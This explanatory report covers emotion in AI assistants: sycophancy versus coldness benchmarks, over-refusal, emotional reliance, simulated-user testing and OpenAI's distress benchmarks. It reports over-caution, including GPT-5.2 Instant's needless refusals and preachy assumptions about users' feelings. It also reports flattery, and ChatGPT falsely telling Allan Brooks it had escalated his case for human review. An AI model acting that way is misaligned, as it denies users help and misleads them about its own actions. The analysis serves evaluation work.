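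In conversations that invited flattery, the "loving" vector was most active in the parts of a reply that indulged the user and less active where Claude gently disagreed. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector to Claude's activations while it wrote made its replies more sycophantic. Subtracting these vectors made the replies less sycophantic but harsher.

One test message produced both the errors this section covers. It came from a user who believes their paintings predict the future and is now scared to paint disasters.

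| Change to the model | Reply |
|---|---|
| None | Politely explains coincidence, proposes a dated and sealed test, suggests talking to someone about the anxiety |
| "Loving" added | Calls the paintings a profound gift and suggests painting joy and healing |
| "Loving" subtracted | Rejects the belief more bluntly |
| "Calm" subtracted | Swears, announces that the user is having a mental breakdown and demands a psychiatrist immediately |

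The changes were a tenth of the usual size of the activations at that layer.

The vectors' effects on behaviour are better established than what they represent. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) challenges the evidence that they encode emotions rather than the vocabulary associated with them. Simple averages of word vectors, which ignore context, could also identify the emotion in a story that never names it, because a story about a desperate man is full of words that usually appear near "desperate". But that criticism doesn't apply to the experiments that changed the model's behaviour, or to a test in which only a number varied. In that test, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as a user's stated dose of a painkiller rose to dangerous levels.

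Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour modelled on people's, and Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) says the results don't show whether models have feelings or experiences. An adjustment that makes replies more flattering matters to the user whether or not the model feels anything.

The experiment also doesn't prove that an assistant has to be less kind to be more honest. Adding a vector pushes the whole reply in one direction, so it can't easily produce a reply that is gentle about the fear and firm about the prophecy. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest training for that combination, which they compare to a trusted adviser.

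### How current models compare

A trusted adviser would score poorly on many tests of sycophancy. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) rewrote human-written replies so that they first showed the writer was listening. Almost every rewritten reply counted as validating or more positive, and measured "social sycophancy" rose. Training a model against such a measure would teach it not to acknowledge feelings.

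*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) avoids this by scoring sycophancy and coldness separately. A simulated user and the model send five messages each, with the user following a plan but adapting to the replies. In 390 scenarios the user presses for unearned agreement or praise, and in another 110 the user shares something that deserves acknowledgement, such as fear or self-doubt. A language-model judge then reads the whole conversation. To score sycophancy, it finds the sentence that most favours the user and works out how much the advice would change without it. To score coldness, it ignores the warm words and checks whether the reply still addresses this particular person.

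With an ordinary prompt, the eight models were often sycophantic and rarely cold. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed the most sycophancy scenarios, 64.4%, and five of the eight models failed about half or more. Grok 4.6 failed the fewest, 26.2%, but was cold in 26.4% of the other scenarios, where no other model exceeded 5.5%. GPT-6 Astra failed nearly as few sycophancy scenarios, 27.4%, and was cold in only 0.9% of the others.

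These rates don't describe everyday chat, because the researchers made two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed. This made the set hard for every model and the comparison unfair to DeepSeek (42.3%), which was also tested. Only about a third of the failures were severe. Nearly all of them (94%) came after the first reply, so a single-message test would have missed them.

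Pulipaka and colleagues then tried a prompt that told the models to put accuracy first. For four models, they also tried a third prompt that asked for both firmness about facts and proportionate warmth.

| Prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold | GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra, cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
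| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The accuracy prompt made every model less sycophantic but colder. Claude Fable 5.1's share of cold replies rose from 1.8% to 12.8%. About half of the new cold replies were severe, while nearly all the remaining sycophancy was mild. The models did not become stubborn, because no model under either prompt ever failed the rule about changing its view when the user gave good evidence.

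The combined prompt kept much of the gain and avoided the coldness. It was tuned by hand against the study's own scoring rules, so it would probably do less well elsewhere. Still, it is evidence that a deployer doesn't have to choose between a flattering assistant and a scolding one. If the shop's programmers add a line about accuracy to stop their assistant from promising refunds, they should also add one about acknowledging the customer.

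### Replies that treat ordinary feeling as an emergency

In autumn 2025, ChatGPT users who objected to excessive caution complained about the router that moved their emotional messages to another model. By early 2026, the complaints were about how the default model talked. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes ChatGPT feel less ‘cringe’ with GPT-5.3 Instant update* (2026) describes a growing number of users who found it stiff and overbearing, and Data Phoenix reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions because it made assumptions about their state of mind.

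In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (3 March 2026), OpenAI conceded that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it could safely answer, sounded preachy, and made "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". It said the new version would cut back on phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath."

The announcement includes both versions' replies to someone who asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant's reply begins, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." Nothing in the question suggested that the person felt broken, and reassurance like this introduces the idea in order to deny it.

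OpenAI presents the GPT-5.3 reply as going straight to the answer. The reply is better, but it still contains three reassurances. Its first sentence explains that people who struggle with dating there don't usually have something wrong with them, a later heading reads "You might not be the problem", and near the end it adds that this is "Not a personal failure". OpenAI chose this reply as its showcase example, so it has not finished fixing the habit.

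Another pair of replies concerns a request for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. The older model's reply began with what it couldn't help with and later included a question about whether this was for a story or for real archery, while the newer model's reply included a question about the arrow's weight.

Few measured rates of over-refusal are available. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.3 Instant "significantly reduces unnecessary refusals" but gives no figure for either model, though the same announcement quantifies factual errors, such as a 26.8% lower rate than earlier models on high-stakes subjects when using the web. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 refused under 1% of harmless requests, with or without the consumer prompt. Such figures make over-refusal look like a minor problem, but they don't count the San Francisco reply, because the model did answer the question.

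*FIGS* comes closer to measuring condescension. One of its rules requires a model to represent the user's feelings accurately, without inventing, exaggerating or dismissing them. The eight models broke this rule in an average of 2% of the relevant scenarios with the ordinary prompt and 15% with the accuracy prompt. A model can break it by telling an annoyed person that she is traumatised or by telling a hurt person that she is mistaken, so these figures don't measure false alarms alone.

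Companies notice excessive caution more easily than flattery, because users complain about an unwanted hotline number but give a thumbs-up to unearned agreement. Complaints and ratings therefore both push a model towards flattery. A developer that corrects for excessive caution without measuring flattery can expect to end up with an overly flattering model, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

### Emotional reliance

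The hardest case is a user who wants the assistant's company more and more. Sofroniew and colleagues tested Claude with a message from someone who has stopped talking to most people because they "don't get me the way you do", and who wants Claude to promise not to object. Before its training as an assistant, the model expressed some concern but also said it was honoured by the trust and proposed "maintaining our special connection". After that training, it said it was concerned and called the user's withdrawal from family a warning sign.

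Many would prefer the second answer, but people disagree about how far an assistant should go to discourage emotional reliance. Anthropic added rules to Claude's prompt against fostering such reliance and later dropped them.

One argument for limits is that users' satisfaction is a poor guide to how an assistant should treat them. GPT-4o's flattery did well in a trial because people liked it, and a lonely person may well give high ratings to a companion that never disagrees and is always available. The company also earns more if that person stays. Warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment were least accurate with sad users, so the risk may also be greatest for the people most likely to come to rely on an assistant. After the April episode, OpenAI named emotional over-reliance among its safety concerns and admitted that it hadn't planned for how much people had begun using ChatGPT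 for deeply personal advice.

The argument for choice is that adults decide for themselves whom they confide in, and that a company knows very little about the lives it would be interfering with. A widower might talk to an assistant every evening and see his daughter on Sundays, while a student talks to it just as often and has stopped answering her friends. Only the student fits the definition of emotional reliance, because the assistant is displacing other people in her life. Their chat logs could look much alike, and a limit on hours would treat them identically. Suggesting that the widower find other support would insult him. For someone who has nobody, less time with the assistant may just mean more time alone. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* made the related point that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users.

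Much of this depends on whether people who rely on an assistant would otherwise turn to other people or to no one. Tests that score a model's replies for reliance can't show this, because they don't measure what happens to the user. Finding out would require a trial that randomly assigned users to different versions of the assistant and followed their friendships for months.

In the meantime, the case for restricting the assistant is much stronger than the case for restricting the user. The widower loses nothing if the assistant doesn't beg people to stay, doesn't criticize their friends and answers directly when they ask whether this is healthy. He does lose something when the assistant limits his sessions or repeatedly refers him elsewhere, and justifying those measures requires better evidence about the particular person than a chat log usually provides. The rules Anthropic deleted included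 both kinds. The ban on asking a person to keep talking restricted only Claude, while the instruction to encourage other sources of support depended on a guess about whether the person already had them.

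## Testing with simulated users

A *user simulator* is a language model that a developer instructs to play the user, so that software can test an assistant over a whole conversation. A shop can use one to test how its assistant treats furious customers without exposing real customers to the assistant's mistakes.

### The test loop

Most of these tests follow the design of τ-bench, a customer-service test that Yao and colleagues published in 2024. The assistant gets a written policy as its system prompt, along with tools that read and change a database. The simulator gets a description of what the customer wants. The two exchange messages until the simulator sends a stop marker or the conversation reaches a length limit. Code then compares the final database with the one the correct actions would have produced, and the assistant passes or fails.

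In a typical retail task from *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026), a customer called Ava Lopez wants to switch payment for a pending order from a nearly empty gift card to her Mastercard, change the delivery address and then hear about cameras. The policy requires the assistant to identify her, get an explicit yes before changing anything, and invent nothing. The simulator's instructions describe her as jumpy and in need of quick reassurance. The simulator must write one line at a time, reveal only what the current step needs, and say it doesn't remember if asked for a fact missing from its instructions.

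In one run, a person took the assistant's place to confirm that the task was possible. The payment method and addresses were correct at the end, so the conversation would pass the database check. But when the simulated customer asked whether a camera was rugged enough for outdoor use, the person answered yes. The shop's records list the camera's resolution, colour, price and whether it is waterproof, but not whether it is rugged, so this answer broke the policy. Checking the final state is objective and takes little effort, but it misses any false or unkind remark that leaves the database unchanged.

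### Average success and Pass^k

An assistant may succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time, so testers repeat each task. *Average success* is the share of all tries that succeed. *Pass^k* is the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds in all of *k* separate tries. If every task were equally hard and the tries were independent, an agent with average success *p* would score

Pass^k = *p*ᵏ

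In one set of Singh and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had an average success rate of 78.6% over three tries per task. The formula predicts a Pass^3 of 0.786³, or 48.6%, but the actual figure was 66.5%. One can also calculate the distribution of successes from the published Pass^1, Pass^2 and Pass^3 figures.

| Successes in three tries | Share of tasks if all were equally hard | GLM-5.3 |
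|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48.6% | 66.5% |
| 2 | 39.7% | 14.3% |
| 1 | 10.8% | 7.9% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 11.3% |

Successes therefore cluster by task. GLM-5.3 handled most tasks every time and never handled about one in nine. Differences in difficulty between kinds of business explain only about 4 points of the 18-point gap between the prediction and the result. Most of the clustering comes from differences between tasks within the same business.

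This is useful to a deployer, because a task that fails every time points to something specific to fix. But Pass^3 probably overstates how consistent the agent would be with real people. Singh and colleagues ran the simulator at its least random setting, so the three tries at a task involved nearly the same customer, while three real customers with the same problem would differ more.

### Emotional customers in ten kinds of business

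τ-Emotion-Bench has 580 tasks. Airlines, shops, telecoms companies and online medical services have 70 tasks each. Schools, basketball, restaurants, travel, cinemas and banks have 50 each. Singh and colleagues reviewed all of them by hand, and only 15 defeated every one of the 18 models they tried.

Each simulated customer has one of 22 emotions from five families: anger, fear, disgust, sadness and enjoyment. Three further settings control how the customer expresses it:

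- politeness (warm, neutral or cold)
- urgency (low, moderate or high)
- trust in the assistant (trusting, cautious or sceptical)

That gives 594 combinations (22 × 3 × 3 × 3). A language model first describes how someone with this task would probably feel. A classifier then picks the combination closest to that description, and the simulator receives it as an instruction in plain English.

Coverage of emotions is uneven because the emotion has to suit the task. The basketball tasks, for example, use only two emotions, both from the same family. In the successful training conversations that Singh and colleagues produced with the same method, excitement and peace made up more than half of the customers' emotions.

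The simulated customer can also leave dissatisfied, for example because the assistant keeps asking needless questions or answers a plea for reassurance with only procedural steps. If the customer leaves before the task is complete, the attempt fails. In 7,048 training conversations with one mid-sized model as the agent, the customer left dissatisfied in 7% overall, 29% in school tasks and under 1% in restaurant tasks.

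Singh and colleagues ran the whole benchmark twice, with a different model simulating the customer each time. They also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,958 successful conversations in which the customer stayed to the end.

| Agent | Average success, Qwen3-235B as customer | Average success, GLM-5.2 as customer | Pass^3, Qwen3-235B as customer | Pass^3, GLM-5.2 as customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
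| GLM-5.3 | 51.9% | 78.6% | 31.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 38.1% | 54.7% | 19.8% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.4% | 37.6% | 8.4% | 22.6% |

### What changing the simulator does

Changing the customer raised GLM-5.3's average success by 27 percentage points, even though the tasks, tools and policies were the same in both runs. In the telecoms tasks, its Pass^3 rose from 2.9% to 40.0%. Depending on which run they saw, a deployer could have concluded that the model was nearly useless for telecoms or that it was mediocre.

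The ranking of the agents changed much less. The same four models had the highest average success in both runs, although DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash led with the Qwen customer and GLM-5.3 led narrowly with the GLM customer. Models from the same family may follow each other more easily, but two simulators are too few to establish that. These scores are therefore better for comparing agents than for predicting how often one will succeed with the public.

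It is unclear why the Qwen customer was so much harder. Singh and colleagues checked whether the simulator might have departed from its instructions. They examined 6,961 failed conversations, flagged 449 customer messages as possibly containing invented facts and confirmed 124 of them, affecting 1.1% of the failed conversations. This low rate offers limited reassurance because the judge was Qwen3-235B, the same model that played the customer in the main results. The check also did not look for customers who overreacted or left without good reason.

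### What a neutral customer could show

Singh and colleagues supply a version of every task without the emotion instruction but report results only for emotional customers, so a low score doesn't show that emotion caused the failures. Their tasks are also long, with correct solutions averaging 6.5 tool calls compared with 3.0 in τ-bench, and agents might fail just as often with a calm customer.

The faults found in testing suggest that much of the difficulty lies in the tasks. Missing or extra actions made up 25% to 36% of faults, depending on the kind of business, while neglect of the customer's feelings made up less than 1.7%. But the most common single fault, at 15.9%, was misunderstanding the request, and anger could contribute to this by making the request harder to follow.

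Running the neutral versions would help, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of emotion, because the emotion instruction also lets the customer's mood affect how much she tells the assistant and allows her to walk out. A fair control would be a calm customer who reveals facts at the same pace and is just as free to leave.

Empathetic replies were associated with more follow-up questions in every group of models. They were also associated with lower success when the customer was happy or, for most groups, afraid. Harder conversations may call for more empathy and more questions, so these results don't show that empathy does harm. They are still a reason to check whether a prompt that asks for warmth also makes the assistant ask unnecessary questions.

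### How simulated customers differ from people

Without special instructions, language models play very agreeable customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in the role of customer across 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Much of this gap probably comes from differences in how the customers wrote, which this comparison of people with GPT-4o, an older model, illustrates.

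| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A person might open with "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", while a simulator often gives a full name, email address, order number and date at once. When something went wrong, people were more likely than simulators to accuse the agent, while simulators were more likely to politely suggest trying another way. An assistant that does well with simulated customers hasn't had to cope with missing information or impatience.

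A newer model won't automatically fix this, since simulators built on more capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Zhou and colleagues also tried a prompt based on their findings. It made some of the simulator's habits more human, but its overall resemblance to people on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Subtracting a fixed amount from every score wouldn't correct for the difference between simulated and real users, because that difference varies with the task and the group of users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. The simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. They were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.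 *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites a finding by Chen that simulated customers understate the differences between real groups.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) objects that the people in these earlier comparisons were also acting, since they were paid participants pursuing goals that researchers had assigned. A simulator can match how such people talk and still be wrong about what a real customer would decide, such as whether to buy or give up. The simulated customer in the original τ-bench stops only when its goal is met. Permission to leave doesn't make a simulator realistic either. In a Google study of shopping conversations, researchers told the simulator to "quit if overly annoyed", but it still differed from real people.

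### Uniform anger and leaked information

Telling a simulator to be emotional can correct its excessive politeness but leave it stuck in one emotion. Singh and colleagues' prompt requires the simulator to reflect its emotional profile "aggressively" in every message. In one of their sample conversations, a customer with a new phone demands speed in her first message and is still writing "Do it now" after the assistant has done everything she asked. A real customer might have calmed down by then. The simulator may adjust its wording during the conversation, but its assigned emotion stays the same, so the benchmark is a poor test of whether an assistant can calm users.

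A simulator can also break the test by revealing too much. *UserProxyBench* (2026) gives the example of a telecoms customer who volunteers a name, "I'm John Smith, by the way", before the agent asks for it. Simulators also invent facts and stop early. In each case the agent no longer faces the intended task, even if its score stays the same. *UserProxyBench* uses the term *functional fidelity* for how well a simulator keeps to the rules of the test. This differs from realism, since a simulator could follow every rule and still sound nothing like a customer.

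These faults can be serious enough to invalidate results. When Arroyo Gallego and colleagues audited the simulator in their study of user states, they found that it had violated both the task information and the rules. They stopped using its conversations to measure how efficiently assistants solved problems. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) routinely audits conversations, marks most of them as valid, invalid or uncertain, and reports these labels next to the assistant's score. Without separate reporting, a simulator's mistake would count as the assistant's failure.

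### Hidden thoughts and changing moods

A more elaborate simulator has a state that changes as the assistant replies. In *EIBench* (2026), the simulated user has scores for anger and trust. After each reply, the simulator changes each score by 1 or 2 points (small), 3 to 5 (medium) or 6 to 8 (large). A generic acknowledgement produces a small change, and a reply that deals with the complaint produces a medium one. The prompt includes a warning against accepting apologies too quickly. Tests can therefore measure recovery, although the model playing the user still rates how much each reply has helped.

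The simulator in *LifeSide* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) first produces a hidden thought containing the user's real distress, then a more guarded message that fits the user's personality. The assistant sees only the message, so the setup is suited to testing whether it notices that "I'm fine" may not be true. Human experts reviewed the invented people and their life events for plausibility, but this doesn't show whether real people hide their distress in the same way.

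In *Mind2Dialogue*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also give the simulated user a hidden state of lasting values and passing moods. They use the resulting conversations to train assistants. They state that these values and moods are settings for the simulator, not measurements of anyone's mind.

Training an assistant with simulated users adds a further risk that its scores may rise without any real improvement. In *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with simulated users in 24 states, which combine three levels of openness, two of emotional intensity and four of trust. They kept the simulator and the program that scored its emotions fixed. If the simulator had learned alongside the assistant, it could have become easier to please, which would have inflated the assistant's scores. Even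 with a fixed simulator, an assistant can still learn habits that please only that simulator.

### A simulated client who opens up in stages

*Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest demonstration of what staged disclosure can add. Motivational interviewing is a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change. The researchers built 83 client profiles from conversations between real smokers and a chatbot. An ordinary simulated client had its whole profile from the start. The staged client, Evoke-Sim, started with only general background. Each turn, separate code released at most one further motive, obstacle or possible next step, and only if the counsellor asked about it properly.

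The staged client has to express mixed feelings about smoking, then more reasons to change, before it commits. If the counsellor presses for commitment too often before then, the client ends the session. Zhu and colleagues tested three chatbot counsellors, including one they instructed to be pushy and confrontational.

| Counsellor | Reached commitment with the ordinary client | Reached commitment with the staged client |
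|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad | 89% | 0% |
| General motivational interviewing | 94% | 23% |
| Designed for this task | 100% | 99% |

The ordinary simulated client barely distinguishes good counselling from bad, since even the bullying counsellor succeeded with it 89% of the time. But the results with the staged client partly follow from the simulator's rules. The code makes the client refuse or defend smoking whenever the counsellor breaks the method's principles, so the bad counsellor had almost no chance. The best counsellor also received the same signals about the conversation's stage that the simulator used. The test therefore measures how well a counsellor follows a theory of good counselling. It doesn't show whether real smokers would respond the same way.

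Zhu and colleagues compared their simulated clients with the real transcripts on one measure, the share of client messages that introduced facts missing from the profile. The rate was 7% for real smokers, 55% for the ordinary simulated client and 47% for the staged one. The real smokers had an advantage because the profiles came from their own conversations, but both simulators evidently still invented a great deal.

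A more direct way to validate a simulator is to have it take over a real conversation partway through, then compare its messages with what the real user wrote next. *UXBench Pro* (2026) does this in 150 cases, scoring content, style and signs of satisfaction separately. Whoever makes the comparison shouldn't know which messages are the real user's. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026), a test for companion chatbots, takes this precaution by giving its model judge a prompt that doesn't indicate whether the user is real.

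### Errors of model graders

Testers can't use code to judge whether a reply was condescending, so they often use another language model as a grader. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues list research showing that these graders can favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own answers. Testers can reduce position bias by swapping the order of the answers, and self-preference by using a grader from a different model family. The choice of grader can also change the result. In Kruthof's study of drift, one grader counted more than five times as many failures by GPT-5.4 as the other did.

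Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's ratings with those of the people who had played the customer. The model overrated the agent's human-likeness by 55% of the scale and its overall quality by 18%. It also overestimated customers' willingness to use the agent again, but slightly underrated the agent on task completion. A deployer who relied on such a grader could believe that customers found a stiff, mechanical assistant pleasant.

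The code's results also differed from people's judgements. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that the code had marked as failures to be successes, and 33% of those it had marked as passes to be failures or only partial successes. Some of these disagreements reflect faults in the test, which counts a correct refusal and a completed request in the same way and has known errors in its tasks. But customers can also be wrong, since someone who is told that a refund has gone through can't see that the database is unchanged. Deployers need both measures because they assess different things.

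Giving the grader more information than the assistant had creates another difficulty. In Wu and colleagues' test, the judge of emotional support reads the user's hidden thoughts, so it can recognise when an assistant has responded to the user's words but missed the distress behind them. But it may also penalise an assistant for missing something nobody could have inferred from the messages. Nine current and recent models averaged 28.7% on this part of the test. Showing human raters only the visible messages could help establish how much of that shortfall was avoidable.

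To check a grader, a deployer can have people rate a sample of the same conversations without seeing its scores. Simple agreement is misleading when most replies are fine. If people pass 90 replies out of 100, a grader that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time without distinguishing good from bad. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

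Here both agreement figures are 0.9, so κ is 0. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) reports a κ of at least 0.72 between people and Gemini 3.1 Pro, based on 500 samples for each measure. That is good agreement, although some of the scoring rules were also used as rewards in training the simulator.

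The extent to which people agree with each other limits how closely a grader can match them. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues' two raters scored 0.96 on a similar measure of agreement when judging whether a reply was correct, but only 0.55 when choosing the better of two replies. No grader could reliably match both raters when choosing the better reply.

A single κ can hide a bias in how a grader scores replies to emotional users. Suppose a grader is accurate when customers are calm but too generous to warm replies when they are upset. If most customers in the sample are calm, κ will still be high, and every change that makes the assistant warmer will look like an improvement. The deployer should compare the grader's average scores with those of human raters separately for each user state, using clinicians as the raters when the simulated user is in crisis.

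## Testing against real conversations

Simulated customers differ from real ones, so a deployer also needs to test its assistant on what people actually write. The table lists five ways to do this, starting with the one furthest from live use.

| Method | What the tester does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of donated transcripts | Reads past conversations that users hand over | People who donate are unusual |
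| Replay | Gives a new model the user's messages from an old conversation | Those messages were answers to the old model |
| Benchmark of difficult production cases | Tests models on hard cases drawn from the live product | Scores don't give everyday error rates |
| Staged release with a comparison group | Gives some users the new version and others the old one | Rare harms require very large groups |
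| Monitoring after release | Searches live conversations for bad replies | Finds only what the detectors recognise |

### The Brooks transcripts

In May 2025, a ChatGPT user named Allan Brooks came to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged this belief and told him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that signals from his future self were evidence he couldn't die. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler (2025) analysed the transcripts, which contain over a million words, with Brooks's permission.

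When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about it. ChatGPT replied that it would immediately escalate the conversation for review. When Brooks asked if that was true, ChatGPT insisted that his distress had automatically triggered a critical moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later it added that the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident".

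ChatGPT had invented all of this. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review or see whether the company's software has flagged a conversation. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him, and the second was a generic message about the model's tendency to make things up.

A deployer can easily test for false promises of this kind. The shop could ask its assistant to pass a complaint to a manager, then check whether the assistant made a tool call to send it. Adler recommends giving the model an up-to-date list of the product's features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly.

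Adler also reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Winsome Marketing describes these tools as classifiers that can detect excessive validation. OpenAI therefore seems to have had the means to find conversations like this one. But flags in an audit don't show that the classifiers were running on Brooks's chats in May, or that anyone at OpenAI received an alert. One disastrous conversation also can't show how often the classifiers would flag harmless ones.

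Brooks's case reached Adler through a *New York Times* reporter who had written about it, so it was selected for having gone badly. An audit like this can show in detail how a conversation goes wrong, but not how often that happens.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Suppose the shop is about to replace the model behind its assistant and wants to know how the new one would have handled last month's complaints. It can replay them by keeping each customer's messages and letting the new model write all the replies. This takes little effort, and the messages are realistically short and impatient because real customers wrote them.

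Replay gives misleading results once a new reply would have changed the customer's next message. In one old conversation, the assistant asks a customer for an order number she has already given, and she writes "I JUST TOLD YOU". The new model reads the number correctly and offers her a replacement kettle, but her next message in the replay is still "I JUST TOLD YOU". The new model must then respond to anger that its own reply didn't cause, and a grader may mark it down for an awkward response.

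Replay can also hide harm. Suppose the woman whose boyfriend left her wanted to send his messages to his office. The old assistant persuaded her not to, and she then asked about sleeping badly. A more flattering model tells her to send them, but her next message in the replay is still the one about sleep, so the test doesn't show the consequences of the bad advice.

The probability of a whole conversation shows where the error comes from:

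P(conversation) = product over all turns of P(reply | history) × P(next message | history and reply)

A new model changes the first factor and also the second, because the second depends on the reply. But a replay keeps the messages people wrote to the old model. Suppose each new reply has a 20% chance of making the user's next recorded message unsuitable. The chance that all the user's messages so far still fit is then 64% at the user's third message (0.8²) and 13% at the tenth (0.8⁹).

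A safer design is to stop the old conversation at a chosen point, have the new model write one reply and score only that reply. Everything the model reads is then authentic, but the history still contains the old model's replies, which the new model might never have written. If a tester gave a new model the first half of Brooks's transcripts, its reply would show whether it can interrupt a delusion that another model has already encouraged, but not whether it would have encouraged the delusion in the first place. Testing that requires a simulated or live user to continue the conversation in response to the new model's replies.

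### OpenAI's production benchmarks

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the update with the version from 15 August on what the company calls Production Benchmarks, sets of deliberately difficult test conversations. These are the results for the sets closest to emotional distress:

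| Test set | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507* | 0.976 |
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 0.273* | 0.926 |
| Users' intent to harm themselves | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Requests for instructions on self-harm | 0.805 | 0.890 |

Each score is the share of replies in which a grading model found nothing that OpenAI's policies disallow. The October model scored 92.6% on the mental health set. The scores don't measure whether the replies were helpful.

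The asterisks mark test sets that OpenAI created for the October launch and then also ran on the August model. OpenAI therefore released the August model without knowing that it would produce disallowed content in nearly three-quarters of these mental health cases.

OpenAI built all the sets around cases where its existing models were not yet responding ideally, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average use. For example, suppose that 200 of 10,000 sensitive conversations are as hard as the benchmark, and that the August model fails 72.7% of those but only 1% of the rest. It would then fail about 243 of the 10,000 conversations, or 2.4%.

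Choosing cases in this way can also exaggerate an improvement. Suppose two models each fail 10% of sensitive conversations, but mostly different ones. A test made only of the first model's failures would score that model near 0 and the second near 0.9, although users would be equally safe with either. OpenAI doesn't say which models' failures went into the new sets. If the sets include the August model's failures, part of the jump from 0.273 to 0.926 comes from the selection.

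Some evidence suggests that the gain was smaller elsewhere. OpenAI also estimated the change in live traffic and had clinicians compare the new model's replies with GPT-4o's.

| Subject | Fall in disallowed replies on the benchmark | Estimated fall in non-compliant replies in live traffic | Fall in undesired replies, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 90% | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 95% | about 80% | 42% |
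| Self-harm and suicide | 44% to 47% | 65% | 52% |

The first two columns use the August model as their baseline and the last uses GPT-4o, so the three figures in each row don't measure the same quantity. The live figure for self-harm also includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced. The model still clearly improved on every measure, but the two most dramatic benchmark results are the least suitable for describing its effect on ordinary users.

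These results also depend on OpenAI's standard of good behaviour. The company wrote detailed guides to ideal and undesired replies, and used them to train the model and to track its performance. A high automated score therefore shows mainly that the model learned OpenAI's guides. Clinicians helped check those guides, but clinicians don't always agree with each other.

### How far the clinicians agreed

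Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies for OpenAI and agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if the clinicians considered half of the replies undesirable, and lower if they considered fewer undesirable.

So clinicians would disagree about roughly one reply in four. Their 39% to 52% reductions can still be meaningful, because disagreements over individual replies can average out across hundreds of them. But because clinicians disagree, an automated score such as 0.976 measures agreement with one written policy, not with clinicians in general.

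### Scores for newer models

OpenAI still uses Production Benchmarks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on all its safety evaluations. The measure is now the safe completion rate, which covers the model's actions as well as its words. OpenAI cautions that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and test data change. Comparing Astra's scores with the 0.976 and 0.926 therefore can't show its progress since October 2025.

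The card also describes a newer kind of test for self-harm and violence, in which the user's intent is clear only from the conversation as a whole. OpenAI ran this test with and without a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations, and Astra improved on every set. For users under 18, Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, including self-harm and emotional reliance.

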